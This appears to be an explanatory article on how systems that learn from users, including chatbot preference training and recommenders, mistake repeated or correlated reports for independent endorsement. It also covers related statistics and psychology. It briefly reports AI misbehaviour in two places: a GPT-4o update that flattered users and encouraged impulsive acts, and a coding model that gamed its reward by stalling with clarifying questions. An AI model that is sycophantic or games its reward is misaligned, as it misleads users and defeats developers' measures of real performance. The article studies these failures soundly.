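# When repetition is mistaken for endorsement in systems that learn from users

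## What a system counts when it learns from users

Many online systems learn from the people who use them. Video services choose what to suggest based on what subscribers have watched, social networks order posts by the reactions they predict, and chatbot companies train new versions on ratings and conversations. Each of these systems has some rule for inferring what people want, or what is true, and most such rules give more weight to inputs that arrive more often. That is sensible when the inputs come from different people who decided independently, but it goes wrong when one person, text or organised group supplies the same input repeatedly, because a plain count is the same in both cases.

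A *report* is a single input, such as a rating, vote, post or article, that states a claim or expresses approval. Its *source* is the person, observation or document its content comes from, and many reports can share one source. An *endorsement* is a person's own judgement that an answer or item is correct or good. Systems receive reports, but their designers usually want to know about endorsements or sources and have to infer them.

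### Where the reports come from

Users give feedback most directly through explicit ratings, such as a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or a number of stars. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an additional training signal.

Users are often reluctant to rate things, so developers also infer approval from behaviour. According to the trade outlet PPC Land, the feed code of the social network X predicts 15 kinds of reaction to each post, including likes, replies, clicks and how long a reader lingers, and combines the predictions into a weighted score. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its programming model Composer on users' responses to it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a loop that turns those responses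 into rewards and can ship a retrained model every five hours. Two of the measures of success are whether the model's edit stays in the user's code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up.

Pairwise votes are a third channel. Arena, a company that runs public rankings of AI models, shows a visitor two anonymous answers to the same prompt and asks which is better. In its *FAQ*, Arena invites visitors to vote as often as they like, saying that every vote improves the ranking's accuracy and diversity. New prompts from a repeat visitor do add some information, but they don't increase the number of voters.

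Systems can also learn from the text of conversations. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as they stood in May 2025, and found that all six companies appear to train on users' chats by default. A chat can teach a model something even if nobody rates it. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the model processes its own earlier answer twice, once as before and once with the user's next message in view. Training then raises or lowers the probability of each word according to whether that message made it more or less likely. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also uses follow-up messages, and adds a reward model that takes account of each user's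 long-term history. Persistent users have more influence here too, because every follow-up makes one training example. Kleine Buening and colleagues drew about 50,000 examples from 14,000 conversations, and a user who argues for twenty turns supplies far more of them than one who gives up after two.

The last channel is published text, which reaches a model in training or when a search tool fetches it to answer a question. Here a report is an article or a post, and claims accumulate across reports. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) studies models that keep learning from the news and must decide which claims to accept while different outlets keep repeating the same claim.

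### Preference training and reward models

*Preference training* adjusts a model so that it gives more of the answers people rated well and fewer of those they rated badly. Ratings are too scarce to cover everything a model might write, so developers commonly train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict them. They then use its scores to train the first model.

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrate the procedure with a real comparison. Someone asked two models who the South African president was. One answered "Jacob Zuma"; the other named Cyril Ramaphosa and warned that political positions change. The person preferred the second answer. A reward model assigns each answer a score r, and the usual assumption, called the Bradley-Terry model, is that only the gap between the scores matters:

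probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Developers fit the reward model by finding the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If answer A won 300 of 400 comparisons with answer B, the best-fitting gap is about 1.1, which gives A a 75% chance. The developers then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for straying too far from the model they started with. Direct preference optimization, a common shortcut, fits the chatbot to the comparisons without a separate reward model.

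That calculation sums over comparisons and gives each the same weight regardless of who made it, so 400 comparisons from a single rater produce the same gap as 400 from 400 raters. Liu, Shi and Sun point out that the standard model assumes all raters share one preference mechanism, although real raters differ in expertise, attention and values. Some researchers give each rater a reliability parameter, so that a careful rater's choices follow the scores more closely than a careless rater's. This improves the model, but on its own it leaves a prolific rater with as many terms in the sum as before. Arena's rankings use the same Bradley-Terry model to compare whole AI models instead of single answers.

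### When repetition counts as confidence

In recommender systems the weight on repetition is often deliberate, and there is a good argument for it. Hu, Koren and Volinsky, in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, set out the classic version in 2008, for a television service that had viewing records and no ratings. Write r for the number of times a person watched a show. Any viewing at all counts as a sign that the person likes it. The confidence c in that sign grows with the count:

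c = 1 + α × r

Setting α to 40 worked well in the paper's experiments. With that setting, the system guesses that a person doesn't care for a show they never watched, with a confidence of 1. If they did watch it, the system guesses that they like it, with a confidence of 41 after one viewing and 401 after ten. The system then looks for a description of every viewer and every show that reproduces these guesses, and the penalty for getting one wrong is proportional to its confidence.

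They reasoned that a single viewing can have many causes unrelated to taste, while repeated viewing more probably reflects the viewer's opinion. They added that a higher count does not mean a stronger liking, since someone may watch their favourite film once and a merely pleasant series every week. A higher count instead increases certainty about one person's attitude to one show.

Even so, the television data forced them to retreat from the plain formula. Some counts ran into the hundreds because a recorder had been taping the same programme for hours a day. Sets stayed on while their owners slept. So Hu and colleagues replaced the count with its logarithm, which flattens large numbers, and cut the weight of shows that followed without a change of channel, by half for the third and by 99% for the fifth. The difference the logarithm makes is large:

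| Viewings by one person | Weight under the plain formula, relative to one viewing | Weight on the logarithmic scale, relative to one viewing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 9.8 | 1.12 |
| 300 | 293 | 1.31 |

Counting in this damped way improved the recommendations. The test measured where the system ranked the shows each person went on to watch, with 0% being the top of that person's list and 50% the average for random order. With confidence weights, those shows ranked at 8.56% on average, compared with 10.49% when the model used only a yes or no for each show. The method is still in use. Apache Spark, a common data-processing toolkit, takes its treatment of clicks and viewing time from the 2008 paper, according to its *Collaborative Filtering* documentation.

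The number c represents certainty about one viewer's preferences, but it also gives that viewer influence over what everyone else sees. All viewers share the same description of each show, which is computed from a sum in which each viewer's term is weighted by that viewer's c. Under the plain formula, one person who watched a show 300 times therefore has as much weight in its description as 293 people who watched it once each.

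### From "often" to "correct"

Reading a high count as a sign of quality or truth takes several inferences, which people tend to make in one jump:

1. Many reports arrived.
2. So many people sent them.
3. So there are many separate judgements.
4. So those people approve.
5. So the answer is correct.

Many reports can come from few people, since one enthusiast can send hundreds. One person or group can also run *fake accounts*, or sockpuppets, which are presented as different people. Creating many identities to gain influence over a system that counts them is called a *Sybil attack*. Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, argue that both users and algorithms "mistake frequency for consensus", and give the arithmetic for a feed in which every post has the same chance of appearing. Someone who adds 300 variants of a message to a feed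 of 100 posts holds 75% of it, and the share approaches 100% as they add more. What a system counts as one user can also be several people. Hu and colleagues suspected that most of their heaviest "viewers" were households in which several people watched the same television.

Even when the people are real and distinct, their judgements may not be separate. A *copy* is a report that repeats an earlier one, word for word or reworded. It adds no new information about the claim, however respectable the person who passes it on. *Collusion* is coordination among distinct people or outlets who present their judgements as separate. It is harder to detect than copying because colluders can each write their own text. Metales and colleagues distinguish whether two texts look alike, whether one derives from the other, whether their writers gathered information separately, and whether the claim is true.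 Software can measure likeness directly but can only estimate derivation, and their study does not establish either of the other two. *Independent reports*, in the strict sense, are reports whose errors are unrelated, so that each adds its full weight of evidence.

Actions that a system counts as approval may not express it. People buy presents they would not want themselves, leave televisions on in empty rooms, and reply to posts on social networks in anger. Even plain praise can be misleading. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied two large collections of chatbot conversations and found that the prompts that drew praise were slightly more toxic than average. When they read these prompts, they saw that users tended to compliment the model for not refusing an improper request, in some cases to coax it further. An absence of complaint is no more reliable.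 At one stage, Composer put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues noticed the falling rate of edits and changed the reward.

The last inference, from approval to correctness, can fail even when the earlier ones hold and the feedback is genuine. OpenAI's April 2025 update made ChatGPT markedly more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive acts. In a small trial before launch, users seemed to like the new model, but some expert testers felt that something was off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response, then began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI said that a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably amplified the problem, since user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable answers.

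### Four cases

If a user presses thumbs-up 300 times on one answer, that amounts to one endorsement, and the other 299 presses show at most that the user meant it. If the presses are on 300 different answers, they are 300 judgements, and a system meant to serve this user should use them all. They still reflect only one person's taste when used as evidence of what users in general like. How such repeated ratings can affect a trained model depends on how the developer pools them.

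When fifty newspapers print the same wire story, each editor's decision to run it is some evidence that the news agency has a good reputation. But the fifty articles contain only what the agency's reporter found out about the event. Newsrooms know this, so under their two-source rule they count sources rather than publications. Such repetition is common and need not involve any intent to deceive. In a sample of 200,000 English-language news articles, Metales and colleagues linked 18.9% to a near-copy at another outlet, and 165 groups of copies each spanned between 11 and 50 outlets. They call the percentage a lower bound because many of the matching articles were outside the sample. Among the pairs they labelled, agency stories were the most common kind, followed by material shared between newspapers with the same owner.

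Ten thousand real fans who vote together are harder to classify. Their votes accurately count how many people care enough about a singer or an AI model to turn out. But they are a poor estimate of what all users prefer, because the organisers selected who voted, and people with no fan club didn't vote. Whether the fans colluded depends on two facts that may both be missing from a log of votes: whether they voted their own opinion or followed an instruction, and whether they let others take the result for ten thousand separate judgements.

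Two laboratories that independently get the same measurement of a quantity give the smallest of the four counts but by far the best evidence of correctness, because unrelated errors would rarely produce the same wrong value. This argument fails if both laboratories bought instruments with the same faulty calibration. The *effective number of sources*, meaning the number of independent reports that a set of dependent ones is equivalent to, then falls from two towards one. For the fifty newspapers, the effective number is close to one.

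### Honest popularity and random mistakes

Mistaking repetition for endorsement is different from following the crowd. Popularity that comes from many separate people is real information. In the television study, when everyone was given the same list of shows, ranked from most to least watched, the shows people later watched were on average 16.46% of the way down the list, compared with 50% for a random order. A designer may still have other reasons to resist popularity, such as giving obscure shows a chance.

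Repeated ratings from one user also affect the result differently from noise. Suppose 1,000 people rate an answer, 600 of them like it, and each has a 5% chance of pressing the wrong button. The expected share of thumbs-up is then 59% instead of 60%. More raters with the same habits bring the observed share closer to 59%, so the errors change the result slightly but leave the majority the same. If there are no errors but one user adds 300 thumbs-down, the share drops to 600 out of 1,300, or 46%, which reverses the majority. Those 300 ratings don't cancel one another because they all point the same way. Ratings from other people only dilute them, as long as the user doesn't add more.

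## When agreement is evidence and when it is only repetition

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, gives how much weight to give a report. A reporter who is right 65% of the time, whether a claim is true or false, will confirm a true claim 65% of the time and a false one 35% of the time. A confirmation therefore multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86. If the claim was equally likely to be true or false beforehand, its probability rises from 50% to 65%.

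Suppose two more reporters of the same quality confirm the claim, and their errors are unrelated to the first reporter's or to each other's. Each multiplies the odds by 1.86 again:

odds after three independent reports = (0.65 / 0.35)³ ≈ 6.4 to 1, a probability of 86.5%

If the other two only copied the first, they would have repeated the claim whether or not it was true, so each copy multiplies the odds by 1 and the probability stays at 65%. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, use the same standard as a benchmark for how language models take in messages. A rational receiver adds up the weight of independent sources, regardless of order, and gives no weight to a second message that is perfectly correlated with the first.

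Two good reporters often agree because both are right, so agreement alone does not show that one copied the other. The test is whether, for a given true answer, a mistake by one makes the same mistake by the other more likely. Two independent reporters who are each right 65% of the time agree on about 55% of yes-or-no questions, while a reporter and a copyist agree on all of them.

### The effective number of sources

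Most real reports lie between these extremes, because the people who wrote them read some of the same documents or share some habits of thought. Survey statisticians worked out long ago how to discount for this. Let each of k reports have an error with variance v (the average squared size of the error, if it has no systematic lean). Let ρ be the correlation between any two errors, running from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. The error in the average of all k reports then has variance

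v × [1 + (k − 1)ρ] / k

whereas the average of n independent reports has variance v / n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective number of sources:

effective number = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

Ten reports whose errors have a correlation of 0.7 provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent reports (10/7.3). Collecting more reports with the same correlation adds almost nothing, because the effective number of independent reports can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation.

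| Correlation between errors | Worth of 10 reports | Worth of 100 | Worth of 1,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 1.37 | 1.42 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The row for 0.01 matters most for systems with huge numbers of users. A correlation that small is hard to notice in ten reports, but it removes nine tenths of the value of a thousand.

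Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, trace the formula to the statistician Leslie Kish, who needed it for surveys that interview several people in one household. People who live together tend to resemble each other, so a third interview in one house adds less information than a first interview in another. If some pairs of reports are more alike than others, the formula uses the average correlation over all pairs as ρ. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied expert estimates with correlated errors and likewise found that dependent sources are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

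Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how many independent votes a panel of nine AI models was worth. The models, from seven developers, read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key was the majority view of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine votes worth 2.18 independent ones. The panel's majority matched the key 72.0% of the time, barely above the best single model's 71.8%. A simulation in which the same models erred independently predicted about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, against roughly 0.02% under independence. Using models from different developers did not help much, since the three most strongly correlated pairs each came from two different developers. The models date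 from 2024 and 2025, so the exact figures may not hold for later models.

### Why unanimity can be weak evidence

The effective number measures how precisely an average estimates a quantity. It doesn't determine how often a majority is right or what a particular pattern of votes implies. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) shows this with a simple model in which, with probability ρ, everyone copies one common vote, and otherwise everyone votes independently. Any two votes then have a correlation of exactly ρ.

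In that model, with ten reporters of 65% reliability and ρ at 0.7, a divided vote can be better evidence than a unanimous one. If all ten confirm a claim, by far the most likely explanation is that they copied a single vote, and the claim has a probability of only 65.2%. If seven confirm it and three deny it, they can't all have copied the same vote, so their votes must be independent. The net margin of four then multiplies the odds by 1.86 four times, which brings the probability to 92%.

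Real groups seldom switch so neatly between total copying and total independence, but the lesson about unanimity still applies to them. Ten independent reporters who are each right 65% of the time would all give the same answer on only about 1.4% of questions. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate how much even excellent independent advisers should disagree. With twenty who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, yet at least two advisers stand on each side 61% of the time. They call disagreement below this baseline a "dissent deficit", and treat it as evidence of dependence once an analyst has allowed for easy questions and unequal ability. The votes on a single question aren't enough to tell, because a unanimously wrong panel looks the same as a unanimously right one.

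### Why the jury theorem needs independence

The classic argument for trusting the majority of a large group is the *Condorcet jury theorem*, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If voters each have the same better-than-even chance of being right and err independently, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the group grows. If each voter is right 65% of the time, the majority is right 72% of the time in a group of three, 85% in a group of eleven, and about 99.9% in a group of 101.

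The theorem works because, when voters' errors are unrelated, the share of correct votes in a large group settles close to 65%, safely above half. This isn't guaranteed when errors are correlated. *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority* gives the extreme case, in which everyone votes the same way, for the better candidate with probability p and for the worse one otherwise, so a million voters are right exactly as often as one. The theorem also depends on competence, because if independent voters are each right less than half the time, adding more of them makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

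Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, found that jurors' votes can fail Condorcet's independence condition even when no one copies or pressures anyone else. The condition requires each vote to respond to the truth separately, as if every juror had found a private clue. But jurors hear the same witnesses and see the same exhibits, so the truth influences their votes through shared evidence. Suppose an observer knows that the defendant is guilty and learns that the first ten jurors voted to acquit. The observer would infer that the evidence is misleading and expect the eleventh juror to get it wrong too. Under Condorcet's assumption, the first ten votes would not help this observer predict the eleventh.

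Dietrich and List separate a juror's skill at reading the evidence from the chance that the evidence points to the truth. They prove that, as the jury grows, the chance that the majority is right approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading, but never exceeds it. Suppose the evidence points to the truth in 90% of cases and each juror interprets it properly 80% of the time. Each juror is then right 74% of the time, including the 2% of cases in which the juror misreads misleading evidence and so reaches the right answer by luck. A majority of eleven jurors is right 89% of the time, and no jury can exceed 90%. If voters were independent and each right 74% of the time, the majority's accuracy would approach 100% as their number grew.

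With those figures and an even prior, a unanimous guilty verdict from an enormous jury raises the probability of guilt to 90%. If "beyond reasonable doubt" means 95%, no jury is large enough to meet that standard, and Dietrich and List remark that even a unanimous jury of ten million would be insufficient. Earlier models of dependent voting allowed for opinion leaders and schools of thought. In most of them, dependence only slowed the approach to near-certainty as long as the correlation was not too high, whereas shared evidence lowers the maximum certainty a jury can reach.

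Most online raters are more like jurors who share evidence than like Condorcet's voters. People who judge a chatbot's answer to a factual question all read the same answer, and many check it against the same few web pages. According to the handbook chapter *Jury theorems*, the claim that huge groups are infallible is incorrect "in almost all real applications".

### A definition of a report that adds nothing

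The formulas so far presuppose that somebody knows the correlation. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, starts one step earlier and defines what it means for a report to contribute nothing. Let Θ be the unknown truth, R the reports a system already has, and Z a new one. The new report adds nothing if

I(Θ; Z | R) = 0

The left-hand side is the *conditional mutual information*, the average amount by which Z reduces uncertainty about Θ for someone who already has R. When it is zero, reading Z should not change that person's belief. Bara calls such a report an *epistemic Sybil*, after the fake identities in a Sybil attack, although an honest person who passes on the news can also produce one.

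In the opening example, with an even prior, one report that is 65% reliable carries 0.066 bits of information, where one bit would settle the question. Three independent reports together carry 0.18 bits, while three copies of the same report still carry only 0.066.

The definition does not refer to wording, authorship or the number of accounts. A translation, summary or rewritten argument adds no evidence if it draws only on what the system already has. It does add evidence if the system never received the original, so redundancy depends on which other reports the system has. Paraphrases by a language model are a borderline case, because the model may correct a report using knowledge acquired in training, and the paraphrase then contains evidence that the original lacked.

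Bara next shows that retelling can't create information. Suppose someone writes a set of reports Y using only a body of evidence E. The information that E and Y jointly hold about the truth can be split up in two ways:

I(Θ; E) + I(Θ; Y | E) = I(Θ; Y) + I(Θ; E | Y)

The second term on the left is zero because Y has no connection to the truth except through E. The second term on the right cannot be negative, so I(Θ; Y) is at most I(Θ; E). Reports derived from fixed evidence therefore contain, taken together, no more information about the truth than the evidence did, however many there are and however much they vary. This is the data-processing inequality, a long-established result in information theory. Bara's contribution is to apply it to systems that can turn one document into hundreds of reports with almost no effort.

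### Copying and corroboration can look the same

A system that receives two matching reports would like to know which case it is in. Bara proves that the content of the reports cannot in general reveal it. Suppose the prior is even, each report is right 70% of the time, and both reports support the claim. If the second is a copy, the correct probability is 70%. If it is independent, the correct probability is

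0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 84.5%

The system receives identical input in both cases, so any fixed rule must return the same number for both. That number misses one of the two correct answers by at least 7.2 percentage points, half the distance between them. Choosing the answer at random doesn't help on average, and the error remains even though the rule is given the reliability of each report.

Knowing the base rate of copying reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If half of all such pairs are copies, the best estimate is 75%. That is correct on average, but about 5 points too high when the second report is a copy and about 9 points too low when it is real corroboration.

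The proof concerns a system that has only the reports, and a record of past answers can supply some of the missing information. Over many questions, a copyist always agrees with the original, while two independent reporters who are each right 70% of the time agree on 58%. Kohli could estimate the correlation between AI judges because all nine had answered the same thousand questions and an answer key was available. New accounts and one-off claims about breaking news have no such record. Bara concludes that in these cases a system needs outside information about where reports came from. Even a complete record of origins would not prove independence, because two separate datasets may sample the same unrepresentative population.

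### Tests with language models

Bara tested these ideas with more than 20,000 calls to language models. Most of the experiments used one small model, which read short memos about the quarterly revenue of invented companies, so it could not know the answers from training. Each memo gave one part of the revenue directly, a second as a percentage of the first, and a third as growth over the previous quarter. The model had to work out the total. The memos were also somewhat inaccurate about the companies' true revenue, so errors came from both the memos and the model's arithmetic.

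In the main test, a pooling rule combined the model's estimates as though they were independent and gave a range that should contain the true revenue 95% of the time. With one report per company, the range contained the true revenue in 94.0% of 300 cases. With 32 reports, all from the same memo, this share (the *coverage*) fell to 26.3%. The rule narrowed the range as if the reports came from 32 separate memos, but the pooled estimate was hardly more accurate.

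A second test held the number of reports at 16 and varied the number of memos behind them. Coverage rose from 40.0% with one memo to 92.7% with 16, the same as for a rule that took account of the reports' origins. This comparison is the strongest part of the study because the overconfidence disappeared once the reports had separate sources, which rules out the explanation that pooling many reports is harmful in itself.

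A third test examined whether software could recover the sources from the text. The method grouped the model's written explanations when their similarity passed a threshold, and counted each group as one source. The four reports being compared came from either one memo or four. A program then replaced their explanations with stock text that was either similar or dissimilar across the reports, leaving the numerical estimates unchanged. Making the text dissimilar raised the average number of groups by 1.425. Using four memos instead of one raised it by 0.040, which is indistinguishable from zero. Bara tried every threshold that could make a difference, and at each one the method either merged at least 85% of the pairs from different memos with similar text or split at least 85% of the pairs from the same memo with dissimilar text.

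The third test was deliberately harsh because the stock text did not depend on the memo at all, so the explanations held no clue to their origin. The near-copies that Metales and colleagues found across newspapers suggest that shared phrases are often a good clue in ordinary writing. The experiment shows that someone who controls the wording can defeat a method of this type, but not how often the method fails on normal text. All three tests also used a single kind of synthetic document, so the size of the effects elsewhere is unknown.

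### When a second reading adds something

It would be a mistake to conclude that every source should count exactly once. A second person who reads a long report may notice a table the first one skipped, and a second attempt at a calculation may catch a slip. Bara's analysis allows for this by splitting the error in each report into two parts: an error in the source, with variance s, and an error in reading it, with variance t. If the reading errors are independent, averaging m readings of the same source leaves an error variance of

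s + t / m

More readings shrink the second term but not the first. If both terms equal 1, the error variance is 2 for a single reading and 1.1 for ten, and it never falls below 1. One reading from each of ten independent sources would bring it down to 0.2. In the earlier formula, ρ is the source's share of the total variance, here one half, so repeated readings of one source never provide more information than two independent reports. Dietrich and List's result is similar, because additional jurors correct one another's misreadings of the evidence but can't correct errors in the evidence itself.

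How much a second reading is worth then depends on who does the reading. In Bara's memo experiment, 32 readings by the small model were worth only about 1.2 independent reports by the effective-number formula. The source accounted for about a third of the variance, so rereading could have roughly tripled the worth of a report if the reading errors had been independent. But the small model tended to repeat its own mistakes, and its reading errors on the same memo had a correlation of about 0.72. Averaging doesn't remove the shared part of these errors, which raises the floor on the error variance from s to s + 0.72t. The raw data fit this estimate, since averaging 32 readings cut the error variance by only 18%.

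The same experiment shows how easily an analyst can underestimate the problem. Bara's first correction accounted for the shared memo but assumed independent reading errors, and its coverage fell to 85%. Adding the measured correlation restored coverage to 94–95% for every number of reports. Bara decided to test the second correction only after seeing the first fail, though the correlation came from a separate set of companies.

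Bay and Yearick point out that when one model is asked the same question repeatedly, a vote among its answers converges on the answer it gives most often. The vote usually settles within a few dozen attempts. If the most common answer is wrong, further attempts make it more likely to win, even though the right answer may have turned up several times. Readers with different training and habits have a better chance of making different mistakes, but Kohli's results show that using readers from different developers does not guarantee this.

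### Counting evidence and counting preferences

Everything above assumes that there is a fact to get right, but for many ratings there may not be one. Whether two drugs interact does not depend on anyone's opinion, but whether a poem is moving or a reply is too chatty may depend entirely on the person. For this reason, Sasahara and colleagues analyze only questions with a true answer and exclude disputes such as whether a policy is fair. On a question of taste, the quantities to estimate are how many people hold each view and how strongly.

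Whether repeated opinions should count separately depends on what they are used to measure. Suppose fifty people come to love a film because they all read the same enthusiastic review. Their opinions may be worth little more than the reviewer's alone as evidence of whether the film portrays a battle accurately. But all fifty do love the film, even though the review shaped their taste, so a system that merged their opinions as duplicates would undercount the film's admirers.

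Correlation between ratings matters when a system infers the preferences of all its users from the ratings of some. Ratings from the same person tend to be similar, so each additional one adds less information than a rating from someone new. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies Kish's correction to texts clustered by author. The correction multiplies the margin of error by the square root of 1 + ρ(B − 1), where B is the number of observations per person and ρ is the correlation between them. If 100 users each give ten thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, and ratings by the same user have a correlation of 0.7, the 1,000 ratings are worth about 137 independent ones. If half are thumbs-up, treating them all as independent gives a margin of error of 3 percentage points, when the correct margin is about 8.

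The correction widens the margin of error but does not change the estimate. When the users who rate far more than others also have different tastes, the estimate is biased towards their tastes, and adjusting the margin does not correct that. To estimate how many people hold a view, a system has to count each person once and consider who is missing from the sample.

Strength of feeling has to be measured separately, because a higher count does not mean a stronger liking, as Hu and colleagues warned about television viewing. Even with a good measure, the majority preference and the average feeling can differ. If 60 people mildly prefer one style of reply, at +1 each, and 40 people strongly dislike it, at −3 each, then most people favour it but the average feeling is −0.6. Choosing whether to follow the majority or the average is a question of fairness, which cannot be settled by collecting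 more data about these hundred people.

Many feedback systems use the same button to record whether an answer is correct and whether the user liked it. A thumbs-up on a medical answer may mean that the user knows it to be correct, or that the user liked its tone. Kohli's answer key has the same ambiguity on a small scale. Kohli notes that where the 100 annotators were sharply divided, the majority label may record the more popular reading of a sentence rather than a correct one. A thousand approvals based on tone are good evidence that users like the tone, but if those users all relied on the same outdated leaflet to judge the dosage, their approvals provide about as much evidence about the dosage as the leaflet alone.

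## How people and language models respond to repeated claims

Reading a copy of a claim should not change how strongly a reader believes it, but neither people nor language models reliably ignore copies. The evidence on people matters because they supply the ratings that these systems learn from. A rater who mistakes repetition for confirmation will sincerely endorse the claim, and the mistake will not be visible in the rating.

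### One expert quoted four times

In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) gave 240 people in the United States invented news articles about whether Japan's economy would keep improving. A third of them read four articles that predicted improvement, each citing a different expert, and one that predicted the opposite. Another third read the same five articles, except that the four optimistic ones all cited the same expert. The rest, the baseline group, read one article on each side. Everyone then rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they agreed that the economy would improve.

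Readers who counted sources would have treated the repeated expert like the baseline group's single expert. In fact their agreement was 13 points above the baseline, almost as high as with four separate experts. The pattern held in two variations, each with 240 new participants, and broke down in another:

| Material | Gain over baseline from four separate sources | Gain over baseline from one source cited four times |
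|---|---|---|
| News articles on Japan's economy | 15 points | 13 points |
| Student essays on a Swedish tax | 12 points | 11 points |
| Japan again, with readers recalling the sources before rating | 14 points | 11 points |
| News articles on a bear at a school | 23 points | 4 points |

The readers picked the cited experts out of a list far more accurately than chance, so they had not simply overlooked the names. The result was the same among those who made no mistakes.

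Readers might have reasoned that journalists check their sources, so four journalists choosing the same expert amounts to a recommendation. Yousif and colleagues tried to rule this out with student essays, since students could not have verified anything and every essay on the majority side gave the same six facts. The repeated source still gained 11 points, but the researchers concede that readers may have thought the students all picked the most persuasive source available.

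In a further experiment, participants first said whether they would find articles more believable if they cited different sources or the same one. Half chose different sources, a third saw no difference and 16% chose the same source. Those who had chosen different sources then showed a gain of 20 points from four experts and 14 points from one expert repeated. Yousif and colleagues found no significant difference between the two gains and concluded that the illusion persists even in people who reject it in principle. That conclusion is too strong, because the comparison involved about 80 people, and a sample that size would miss a real six-point gap roughly three times in four. The experiment does show that repeating one source still substantially persuades people who say different sources are more believable.

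The bear articles are the exception. When all four reports of a bear came from one student, readers discounted them almost completely. Perhaps they understood that each extra witness makes a separate observation, whereas four economists may all rely on the same statistics.

Saoirse Connor Desai, a psychologist at the University of New South Wales (UNSW), tested a version of that explanation with colleagues. According to UNSW's *How can we get better at telling misinformation from reliable expert consensus?*, they repeated the experiment with an invented tax policy and told some readers of separate sources that the sources had used different data and methods. Those readers were more convinced than people who saw one source repeated. Only readers of separate sources were told this, so it increased the credit they gave to independent sources but did not reduce the credit others gave to repetition.

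The team then showed 200 people invented social media posts about an election, and later ran an extended version with 365 more people. When it was clear that the pollsters had worked separately, people trusted several polls more than one poll quoted several times, but they still gave the repeated poll some extra weight. Connor Desai offers two explanations for this extra weight: repetition may make a claim familiar, or people may infer that everyone cites a particular source because it is the best one.

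### Familiarity and inferred agreement

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people rate a statement as truer when they have seen or heard it before, which they call the *illusory truth effect*. The usual explanation is that a familiar idea is easier to process and people take that ease as a sign of truth. If so, it shouldn't matter who repeated the idea or in what words. Another possible explanation is that people take repetition as a sign that a claim is widely accepted. In that case, three people making the claim should be more persuasive than one person making it three times.

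In *Repeated by Many Versus Repeated by One*, Pillai and Fazio compared the two in three experiments with 718 participants. People first read a long series of news headlines and said how interesting each one was. Repeated headlines appeared three times, mixed in with unrelated ones. Participants then rated the truth of old and new headlines on a scale from 1 to 6. The first experiment varied the wording, the second varied the number of people who appeared to have shared the headline, and the third varied both.

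| Experiment | New headline | Same wording or one sharer | Different wordings or three sharers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording only | 3.64 | 3.84 | 3.81 |
| Sharers only | 3.66 | 3.81 | 3.79 |
| Both | 3.64 | 3.81 | 3.82 |

Repetition raised belief each time, with no detectable difference between repetition by one person and by three. A follow-up analysis found the data 8 to 12 times more probable if the two kinds of repetition had equal effects than if they differed, which suggests that the null result wasn't simply due to a small study.

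Participants were poor at judging how many people had shared a headline. In the second experiment, their average estimate was 1.92 people when only one had shared it and 2.11 when three had. In the third experiment, Pillai and Fazio also asked what percentage of social media users would believe each headline. The average guess was 56.2% for new headlines, 60.0% for those repeated by one person and 59.9% for those repeated by three. Repetition therefore made people think a claim was more widely believed, but repetition by one person raised their estimates about as much as repetition by three.

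This result has limited generality because the headlines were all true and moderately plausible, and the sharers were strangers in photographs. Only 11.5% of participants suggested, unprompted, that the sharers had passed the news on because they believed it. People may pay more attention to who is speaking when the speaker is a friend or a doctor.

Three repetitions may also be too few for the number of sources to matter. *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus* reports two experiments in which people rated a claim after seeing more and more supporting posts on a mock social network. One repeated source and several independent sources had similar influence at first, but the independent sources had more as the posts accumulated. The way claims are presented also matters. In the UNSW polling experiments, readers could compare the sources because they were explicit and all the posts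 concerned one question, whereas Pillai and Fazio's participants had to recall who had said what.

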